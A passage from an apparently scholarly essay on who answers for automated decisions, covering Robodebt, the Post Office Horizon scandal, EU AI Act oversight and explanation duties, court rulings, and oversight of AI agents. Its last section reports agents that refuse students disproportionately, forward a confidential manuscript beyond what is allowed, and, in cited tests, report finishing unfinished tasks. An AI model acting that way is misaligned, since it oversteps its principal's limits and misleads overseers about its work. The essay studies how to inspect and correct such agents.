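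The result for two actions is a little worrying because it suggests that an organisation can take away most of a reviewer's choices without making her feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". For example, the caseworker might have one button marked "confirm" and another marked "refer to manager", while the manager sends every referral back unchanged. She would have no influence over the payment, and even if she felt responsible for it, that would not be evidence that she was. The experiment can't show how she would feel, since its participants had real choices and nothing at stake, and few of them are likely to have had experience with drones.

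*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and whether the organisation protects them when they do. Protection is also worth considering before blaming the caseworker. A reviewer whose contract won't be renewed if she overrules the score has an excuse, even if the agency's manual gives her the authority to overrule it.

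A powerless reviewer can still be useful to an agency if her presence makes its decisions look legitimate, but whether it does is unclear. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses a finding that suggests merely having human oversight may not make a decision seem fairer. Perhaps people care more about whether the human can change the decision.

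According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, an algorithm in Australia decides how much home care older people receive, using information entered by professional assessors. The assessors may not change the result, even if they think it clinically wrong. Ian Anderson, the federal ombudsman, called the tool a "black box" and wanted the law changed so that assessors could correct it. Until then, people who get too little help will probably complain to their assessor, who can neither explain nor correct the result.

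### Robodebt, a calculation anyone could check

The Robodebt scheme was simple enough to understand without an expert. The Australian government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefit payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

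Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her A$26,000 income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (The real rules were more complicated.) With earnings of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$125. The scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights and send her a demand for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

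Any official with a pocket calculator could have found this problem, but a test might have found nothing wrong, because the software divided by 26 correctly. The error was a legal one, using the result as proof of a debt. In 2014, before the scheme started, legal advice within the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

People outside the department also examined the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the scheme continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated that year. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman (*Operation Myrtleford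 Investigation Report*, 2026). Outsiders could therefore inspect the method, and some did so competently, but they lacked the power to stop it or did not get honest answers.

The first people blamed were those who received the debt letters. SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, a Russian-language report from an Australian public broadcaster, describes Nicole Hibberd-Smith, a mother of three who had claimed a benefit in 2016 after her husband died unexpectedly. A letter told her that she owed A$3,000, threatened legal action, and asked her to check her income details. She tried to reach a legal advice centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed the money to pay. Although she could in theory inspect the calculation, she was left to disprove a debt that the government had not properly established.

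She was one of 433,000 people against whom the government had unlawfully raised debts, worth about US$1.2 billion in total, according to a minister's estimate quoted in TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. The scheme ended in 2019, the year the Federal Court found it unlawful. The government later settled a class action, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised for the distress without admitting legal liability.

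A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme crude and cruel, and neither fair nor legal. According to SBS, her 990-page report criticised how government had worked and made 57 recommendations, including legal advice and checks to ensure data-matching programmes are lawful. A sealed chapter referred individuals to other bodies for investigation.

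NACC received six of those names. It first decided not to investigate, then reconsidered after its inspector found that its commissioner had not properly kept out of that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*. In March 2026 it found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing a submission to Cabinet in 2015.

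NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had been the social services minister when the scheme began. His *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) says the findings support his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. That is some excuse, since a minister can reasonably assume that somebody has checked a method his department has used for years. But the excuse is weaker for someone who proposes to use the method on a far larger scale and with far less human checking. NACC was also considering whether these people were corrupt, which is a narrower question than whether they were to blame. An official could have carelessly failed to ask whether averaging was legal without being corrupt.

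Nobody is likely to go to prison over Robodebt. NACC decided not to refer Wilson and Withnell to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains part of the difficulty. An anti-corruption commission can force witnesses to answer its questions, but prosecutors may not then use those answers against them. The scheme had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and she called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

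### Horizon, a system its users could not examine

In Britain, the people who were blamed had no way to check how the system worked. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions and compared Horizon's balance with the cash in the till. If the till held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally expected them to pay the difference. Software faults made cash appear missing when it wasn't.

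Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions, and watched the shortfall double on the screen. She had no way to find out why the figure was wrong or why it had changed. Sub-postmasters could print out their branch's transactions, but Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely.

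Each sub-postmaster saw only one branch. An unexplained shortfall at one branch looks like theft or carelessness, but the same complaint from hundreds of branches looks like a software fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu could compare branches. Sub-postmasters could do so only after they had found each other, and 555 of them eventually took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 the court ruled that bugs in the Horizon software could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

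The Post Office had already had several chances to learn this. In 2012 it hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight to investigate the complaints. The firm's interim report in 2013 described defects that had affected dozens of branches. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015. Like the tribunal in Australia, Second Sight had found a problem but had no authority to make anyone act on it.

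Access to Fujitsu's error records might have saved many sub-postmasters. English law started from the assumption that the software was not at fault, and a sub-postmaster with those records could have shown a court that it was a plausible cause of the shortfall. In Robodebt, by contrast, the averaging rule was simple, and its victims mainly needed officials to obey the law.

### The presumption that the computer was working

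Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The requirement came from section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought it impractical as computers became more complex, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then fell back on an older rule of common law, which works like this:

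1. The prosecutor produces a record from the machine.
2. The court presumes that the machine was in order, unless there is evidence that it wasn't.
3. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecutor has to prove that the record is reliable.

This is reasonable for a parking meter or a speed camera, because it saves everyone from proving the obvious and a driver can ask for the calibration certificate. The third step is difficult to reach. An accused sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and, in many cases, the prosecutor.

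The presumption also involves a statistical mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 12,000 branches and the software creates a serious false shortfall at one branch in a thousand each year. It works properly at 99.9% of branches but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year, or 192 in 16 years. If real thefts cause another 12 shortfalls a year, half of the people with missing money are innocent. "Horizon generally works" was therefore a poor answer to someone with an unexplained shortfall, because the court needed to know how often a shortfall meant theft.

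The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. Some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. Hamilton, who had signed off balances that she knew did not match the cash, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Defendants could also have challenged the presumption if the Post Office had disclosed the faults it knew about. When the Court of Appeal quashed Hamilton's conviction and 38 others in 2021, it criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Still, the presumption made concealment more effective, because the defence had to raise the issue and the prosecution held most of the information. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

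About 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted in the Post Office Horizon scandal, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 went to prison. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, Williams concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. Some employees knew that its successor also had bugs.

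Williams also wrote that Fujitsu employees had known of the bugs and that Post Office officials should have known, but had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". "Should have known" expresses the epistemic condition, which fits officials who could have asked Fujitsu for the error records but not a sub-postmaster who would have been refused them. But the first volume covered harm and compensation, and Williams left his detailed conclusions on who was at fault to a later one, as The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports.

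The government had paid out more than £1 billion in compensation by June 2025, though Hyde's *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial. Deciding whom to punish is taking even longer. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported in May 2026 that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and were working through eight million documents. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* report that police said at the end of November they were focusing on 15 suspects. Police hope to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but have warned that it could take up to five years longer without more staff.

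## What must be open to inspection by law, and whom does the law hold responsible?

Sub-postmasters accused over Horizon's figures needed evidence that their accusers held. A law can prevent this by giving more people access to the evidence, or by making whoever withholds it bear the consequences. The people allowed to inspect a system may not be the people responsible for its errors, so each law has to be checked for both who may inspect and who is responsible.

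Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country. Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The fraud software would probably fall under Annex III, because the agency uses it to stop people's benefits.

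### Logs, instructions and overseers

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article lists what the log must contain, including the data that led to a match and who verified the result. It has no such list for fraud software, so the provider has some freedom to decide whether the log records enough for an inspector to rerun the man's claim.

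The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would hardly suit an agency whose claimants have a year to appeal, since the logs may be gone if the man appeals after eight months.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this kind leave out too much. It reports that current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles or from how people exercise oversight. In the benefits office, such a log would show that the software produced a score of 0.82 at 10:14, but it might not show whether the caseworker opened the man's file, which matters more for deciding whether she was careless.

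The deployer also receives instructions. *Article 13* requires the provider to state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could make it dangerous, and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. If the provider thought it appropriate to report performance by group, the agency would learn that the software wrongly flags 30% of honest claimants in group A. The man himself would not, since the instructions go to the agency. Most of this is transparency rather than inspection, and the article doesn't require a tool that would let the agency run its own test claims.

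The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Competence and authority were two of the six conditions for blaming a caseworker who could have inspected a decision. The articles don't mention time, though "support" could include it, and they can't guarantee that an inspection would reveal the error. They also don't generally require her to inspect each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control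 or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate there.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides these duties badly. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices, and its causes include motivation and organisation as well as design. The fraud software's provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency gives a caseworker 2.4 minutes for each claim. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too heavily on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

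There is a good case for the Act to regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. Awareness may not help much, since physicians who had taken a course in evaluating AI output still did worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors. An official inspector could also check compliance with a workload limit by counting claims, without knowing which were fraudulent.

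### Who answers under the AI Act, and from when

The Act imposes duties on providers and deployers, and regulators can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of these duties. Each country decides how far it will fine public authorities. The agency must train and equip the caseworker, and the Act doesn't penalise her for missing an error.

Someone who works for herself, such as a doctor with her own practice, could be both the deployer and the relying person. The online edition of *Article 13* includes the Act's definition of a deployer, which is any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. As a deployer, the doctor would have to follow the instructions and monitor the system, and could be fined if she didn't. She would be liable because, unlike the caseworker, she controls how the practice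 uses the system.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the agency bought its software in 2025 and the design stays the same, its caseworkers may have to wait until 2030 for the oversight measures that the Act requires.

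The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on providers and deployers, who must now take measures to *support* their employees' understanding of AI rather than *ensure* that it is sufficient. Overseers will still have to be competent once that separate requirement applies.

The Act gives outsiders some access too. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, may obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises the market. The European Union's Omnibus strengthened this by requiring that authority to get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. Where documents are not enough, the 2024 text lets the equality commission ask the authority to organise a technical test, such as the auditor's test on a thousand old claims. The authority can demand source code, but only after documents and other tests have proved insufficient.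 This order suits the limits of what a learning system's source code can reveal.

### An explanation for the claimant

The man can't run a test, but he may be entitled to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to people who are significantly affected by a decision and consider the effect adverse. It covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The agency, not the provider, has to explain what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if the provider has told it almost nothing. An agency that expects such requests therefore has a reason to insist on better information before it buys.

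BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision, and that merely saying a company used AI is not enough. On this view, the agency would have to tell the man about the postcode if it made his treatment discriminatory. The article itself requires only "clear and meaningful" explanations, and courts have yet to decide how much that includes.

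It is also unclear when the right begins. Before the Omnibus existed, the Austrian ministry Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postpones parts of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth, so on a literal reading the man can already demand his explanation. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The agency could therefore reply that its software won't be high-risk until December 2027. The literal reading seems better for systems that Annex III plainly describes, though the agency's reply has some merit.

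Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc published an essay on what the article adds to the right to an explanation under EU data protection law. The main difference is that the data protection right covers only decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a caseworker makes herself after considering the software's score.

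### Can a score be a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows *solely* automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might try to avoid these limits by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave that person a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and broadly how its method worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

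In December 2023 the court ruled against SCHUFA's argument. Nannini recounts in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* that the court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Such a decision is lawful only if it falls under one of the exceptions and comes with the required safeguards. The ruling places the duties on the organisation that has the relevant information, so a credit agency can't avoid them by referring people to a lender that lacks it.

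The court was deciding whether Article 22 applied, not who deserved blame for the refusal, so its ruling doesn't clear the bank's employee of responsibility. The ruling also concerned two organisations and a contract, so it doesn't directly settle the case of an agency whose caseworker acts on a score the agency calculated itself. But the reasoning applies fairly well there too. If the caseworker stops every payment with a score above 0.80, it would be odd for Article 22 to apply when an outside company supplies the score but not when the agency runs the same software itself.

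In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much humans had contributed to Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its platform after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found too little evidence of real review and described the human involvement as hardly more than symbolic. An employee's name on a decision was not enough; Uber would have had to show what its reviewers knew and did, which many logs leave out.

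### What a person may learn about a score

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Nannini describes one group, including Selbst and Powles, who took this to include an explanation of the individual decision. Another group, including Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argued that such a right appears only in an introductory recital, not in the binding articles. They thought the GDPR entitled people to learn how a system works in general, but not why it decided as it did in their case.

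The Court of Justice largely sided with the first group in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her creditworthiness as too low. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

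The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is the same test as changing the man's postcode and running his claim again, except that the company runs it and chooses what to report. Pamuk sees this as the danger in counterfactual explanations.

The court's ruling on trade secrets provided a partial remedy. A company that considers information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. So the customer may receive only a short explanation, but an independent body can check it against the material behind it. Nannini reports that the legal scholar Margot Kaminski had already read the GDPR as a layered system of this kind, with deeper access for regulators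 and experts than for individuals.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was in a separate package from the AI Omnibus, which did not amend the GDPR. Britain has already changed its own version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated if there was no *meaningful* human involvement. Under that wording too, the rules would cover a decision in which a caseworker merely confirmed a score.

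### When secrecy counts against the manufacturer

While data protection law gives people information, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to turn it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

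Consider the radiologist who deferred to an AI system that classified a malignant tumour as benign. Suppose the patient's family sues the manufacturer. They would ordinarily have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, and they can do neither if they can't examine it. The directive helps them as follows:

1. If the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
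2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but proving the case would still be excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the family shows that what it presumes is likely.
4. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence of its own.

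The third step is aimed at systems like neural networks. The directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain an AI system's inner workings to prove causation. The family doesn't have to explain those workings or why they are hard to explain.

One wrong classification doesn't show that a defect is likely, because a good system also misses some tumours. The disclosed tests would be much better evidence if they showed that the software misses one tumour in twenty overall but one in four of the patient's type. The family would then have inspected the system's behaviour without knowing how the network works, and the manufacturer would have to respond to that evidence.

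A manufacturer that can inspect its own product is better able to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the hospital had used the wrong scanner settings. If even its own engineers can't test the product properly, the presumption may stand. Matthias's lift manufacturer, by contrast, escaped responsibility by pointing out that the lift had changed its own parameters. Under the directive, a court considers a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether the product is defective. A manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless the country has excluded that defence.

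Missing logs can also count against the manufacturer. A court presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the recitals mention products that lack a legally required logging function. For AI in medical devices, a breach of the AI Act's logging duty should be able to trigger this presumption from August 2028.

Under the directive, the manufacturer's liability to the family stays the same even if the radiologist was also careless, though national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from him or his hospital. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so the radiologist isn't liable under it. National medical malpractice law determines whether he was negligent.

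The man whose benefit was stopped gains much less from these rules. The directive compensates for death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for purely financial losses or discrimination alone. He would have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or the law on public authorities.

### Teachers and source code in Italy

Italian courts had to apply ordinary administrative law to an algorithm before the AI Act existed. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, describes software that the education ministry commissioned from a private company to assign thousands of teachers to schools across the country. The software malfunctioned and ranked some teachers above colleagues with better scores. When teachers asked to see how it worked, the ministry refused, saying it had no administrative documents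 to show, only source code protected by intellectual property law.

The courts rejected this. They treated the software as equivalent to an administrative act, so the teachers had the same right of access to it as to a file. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm used for such decisions must be *knowable*, even though its rules are not written in legal language, and that a judge must be able to review it fully. In December 2019, the court added that a company that supplies software for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power.

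A right to see the source code may not help a teacher much. Iorio thinks that seeing the code doesn't make the legal reasoning intelligible, and that authorities should therefore prefer open-source tools and provide transparency before they decide, while people can still object. Besides the code, the Council of State's standard covers who made the software, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions and what priorities its makers set. This would include the benefits agency's choice of 0.80.

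Under the same line of cases, the decision must be attributable to the authority with the power to make it, and that authority must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful. A human official must be able to confirm or reject what the software produces. So the Italian ministry can't defend itself by blaming the algorithm or its supplier. It also can't argue that it was unable to check the software, because using software it couldn't check would itself breach the rules.

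In these cases, courts decide whether an administrative act is valid, and they can annul it without finding anyone at fault. Who should pay compensation is less settled. Iorio considers holding the authority liable if it intentionally or negligently chose the wrong software, perhaps under the civil code's rule on hazardous activities. Iorio also considers the developers, if they trained the software badly, but doesn't list the official who followed its output.

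### A secret score in Wisconsin

American courts have sometimes allowed the state to rely on a score that nobody in the courtroom could examine. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report to the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis high on all its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

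Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company treated its method as a trade secret. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that much of the input came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check whether the information was correct. He still could not check whether the software weighed that information properly. For example, the fraud software might have the man's correct postcode and still be wrong to use it.

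The court ruled that the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. It also required any report containing the scores to include warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders too high, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

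Warnings alert a judge to problems with the score, but she can't work out from them how much to discount it. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who had read several warnings about a misleading summary still did worse when it was wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The requirement to give independent reasons is more useful because an appeal court can check them. However, a judge can find reasons for a sentence after a score has influenced her.

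Under Loomis, the judge is responsible for the sentence whether or not she can inspect the tool, and she has to justify it without relying on the score. An appeal can change the sentence, but she can't be held liable for damages if she makes a mistake, because American judges are immune from such claims over their judicial decisions. The company that made the tool was not a party to the case.

A federal court in Texas was less accepting of secrecy a year later. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate its teachers and could dismiss those with poor ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and suggested that the proper remedy was to abolish the policy and let the company keep its formula secret. That remedy is sensible, because even if the company is entitled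 to secrecy, it isn't entitled to have a public authority use the formula to fire people.

### Does the power to inspect make the relying person liable?

None of these rules makes people liable for relying on an automated decision just because they could have inspected it. Most of the rules impose duties on organisations, and when they place a burden on a party because of what it could have shown or examined, that party is usually the manufacturer or the authority.

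Under Article 82 of the GDPR, for example, whoever decides how and why to process personal data must compensate people for unlawful processing, unless they prove that they were in no way responsible. In the benefits case, the agency makes those decisions. The Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case against the German company juris (C-741/21), that an organisation can't avoid liability by blaming an employee's mistake. The agency therefore couldn't avoid paying the man by showing that the caseworker had a query tool and never opened it.

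National laws on officials often protect her as well. Germany's constitution generally makes the state pay when an official breaches a duty towards a member of the public. The state can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Skipping one available check among 200 claims would probably not be gross negligence, though ignoring a known fault for a year might be.

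Criminal law may come to include the control condition. Iorio reports that Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires the government to write criteria for criminal liability involving AI that consider how much control a person actually had over the system. If the government does so, an official who could see the fault but could not overrule the score would have a good defence.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it gave up in 2025, would have helped victims who had to prove fault by the user of a system. If the user of a high-risk system had ignored the instructions, a court could have presumed that this fault caused the harmful output. The presumption would have required a breach of duty, so an opportunity to inspect the system would not have been enough. Inspectability would also have helped the defendant in one respect, because the presumption for high-risk systems would not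 have applied if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link.

Ordinary negligence law still applies, and the ability to inspect can matter a great deal under it. If a doctor didn't open a scan that a reasonable doctor would have opened, the patient's lawyer will argue that the doctor could have done so with one click. The lawyer must still show that the doctor should have looked and that looking would probably have changed the outcome.

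An agency can discipline a caseworker on weaker grounds than a court would need to hold her financially liable. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the agency will have certificates showing that it trained her, a manual giving her authority to overrule scores, and logs showing that she did not overrule them. It may have no record of how many claims it gave her on the day of the decision. If logs are used to help decide who was at fault, the agency should also have to keep records of her workload, and she should be able to obtain both.

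## Who answers for an AI agent whose actions can be read only afterwards?

A caseworker who has to explain a stopped payment at least knows which decision people are asking about, because she saw a score, could have opened the file, and pressed a button. When an *AI agent* acts, there may be nobody with that knowledge. An AI agent is software that receives a goal, works out the steps itself and carries them out, for instance by sending emails or searching websites. The person it acts for, its *principal*, may see the individual steps only if she later reads the record of the agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of actions it took.

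If the agent deals with 40 messages an hour and she needs a minute to judge each one, approving every step would take her 40 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer the messages herself. Reading a summary once a month takes far less time, but it comes too late for anyone the agent harmed in the first week.

### A week of reasonable refusals

In a 2026 paper on overseeing agents, Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that works for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down requests that seem unimportant. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already booked the time, so it is mostly students who are refused. By the end of the week they have lost their supervision, which she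 would never have agreed to.

Suppose the agent received 60 requests that week and turned down 15 of the 20 from students (75%) and 8 of the 40 from everyone else (20%). As with groups A and B in the auditor's test, no single case shows the difference. The agent is harder to check than the fraud model, though, because its earlier actions create the reasons for its later ones. If it gives Thursday afternoon to a journalist on Monday, it is right to tell a student on Wednesday that Thursday is full. An inspector who looked only at Wednesday's refusal would approve it.

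In Baum and colleagues' other example, the agent repeatedly forwards an unpublished manuscript, each time for a reason that is good on its own, such as a colleague's request. After half a dozen such emails, the manuscript is circulating more widely than the principal's duty of confidentiality allows.

Baum and colleagues explain both examples by distinguishing *proximal reasons* from *distal reasons*. Proximal reasons concern the action at hand, such as a full calendar. Distal reasons are the plans, commitments and values behind the whole task, such as the group head's commitment to teaching. A self-driving car can brake and merge at the right moments and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A human secretary picks up distal reasons from colleagues, and the head of the group can ask him whether he sees why the students matter. Baum and colleagues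 think that neither method works reliably with an AI agent, so the principal has to write these reasons down before the agent starts.

### The normative agenda

They call the result a *normative agenda*. The principal uses it to set out the agent's goals and their priorities, what the agent may and may not do, and what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case. She also lists *escalation triggers*, conditions that require the agent to hand over to a person. The head of the research group might write that the agent may never send manuscripts outside the group, that supervision matters more than press interviews, and that the agent must ask her before it refuses the same student twice.

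Much of this content comes from her roles. She supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules, and has a contract with a funder. These roles can conflict, as when a student urgently needs her on the day a report is due, and the agent will resolve the conflict somehow if she doesn't. She also can't foresee every exception. The agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but perhaps not when the journalist is an old collaborator.

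Baum and colleagues therefore expect the first version to be incomplete, and propose a repeating cycle:

1. In the *specification* phase, the principal writes the agenda.
2. In the *runtime* phase, the agent acts, and calls on her only if one of the triggers applies.
3. In the *inspection* phase, she reads what it did against the agenda, and then revises the agenda.

The student refusals would show her that she had a priority she never wrote down. Inspection might also reveal a conflict she hadn't thought about, or prompt a student to object to a priority she had set deliberately.

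An agenda is useless if the agent ignores it. Baum and colleagues require the agent to *track* it, meaning the agent would act differently if the agenda were different. She could test this in much the same way as the auditor tested the postcode, by giving a copy of the agent last week's requests in a closed test environment, first with the sentence about supervision and then without it. If the refusals stay the same, the sentence has no effect on them.

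### What the records must allow

Baum and colleagues set three requirements for inspecting trajectories. One is that the system must keep enough of the reasoning behind each action for someone to work out how the action relates to the agenda. An entry containing only "declined, 14:05" fails this requirement because it doesn't show whether the agent considered that the request came from a student. The log should also record what happened, because the agent's written reasoning may not be what produced the action. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

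The inspector must also be able to see patterns across many actions. A search tool that can count refusals by type of correspondent would reveal the 75% in seconds, provided the log records who asked. But she has to think of counting by that category, and a principal who forgot her students when writing the agenda may forget them again when reading the log, which is a good reason to let other people inspect it too.

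Finally, the records must be manageable for the person who has to inspect them. A million written justifications would not be, even if every one were correct. At 40 actions an hour, the secretary agent produces about 1,600 entries in a 40-hour week. Its principal couldn't read them all, but she could read a sample, look at the totals and open the cases that triggered an alert.

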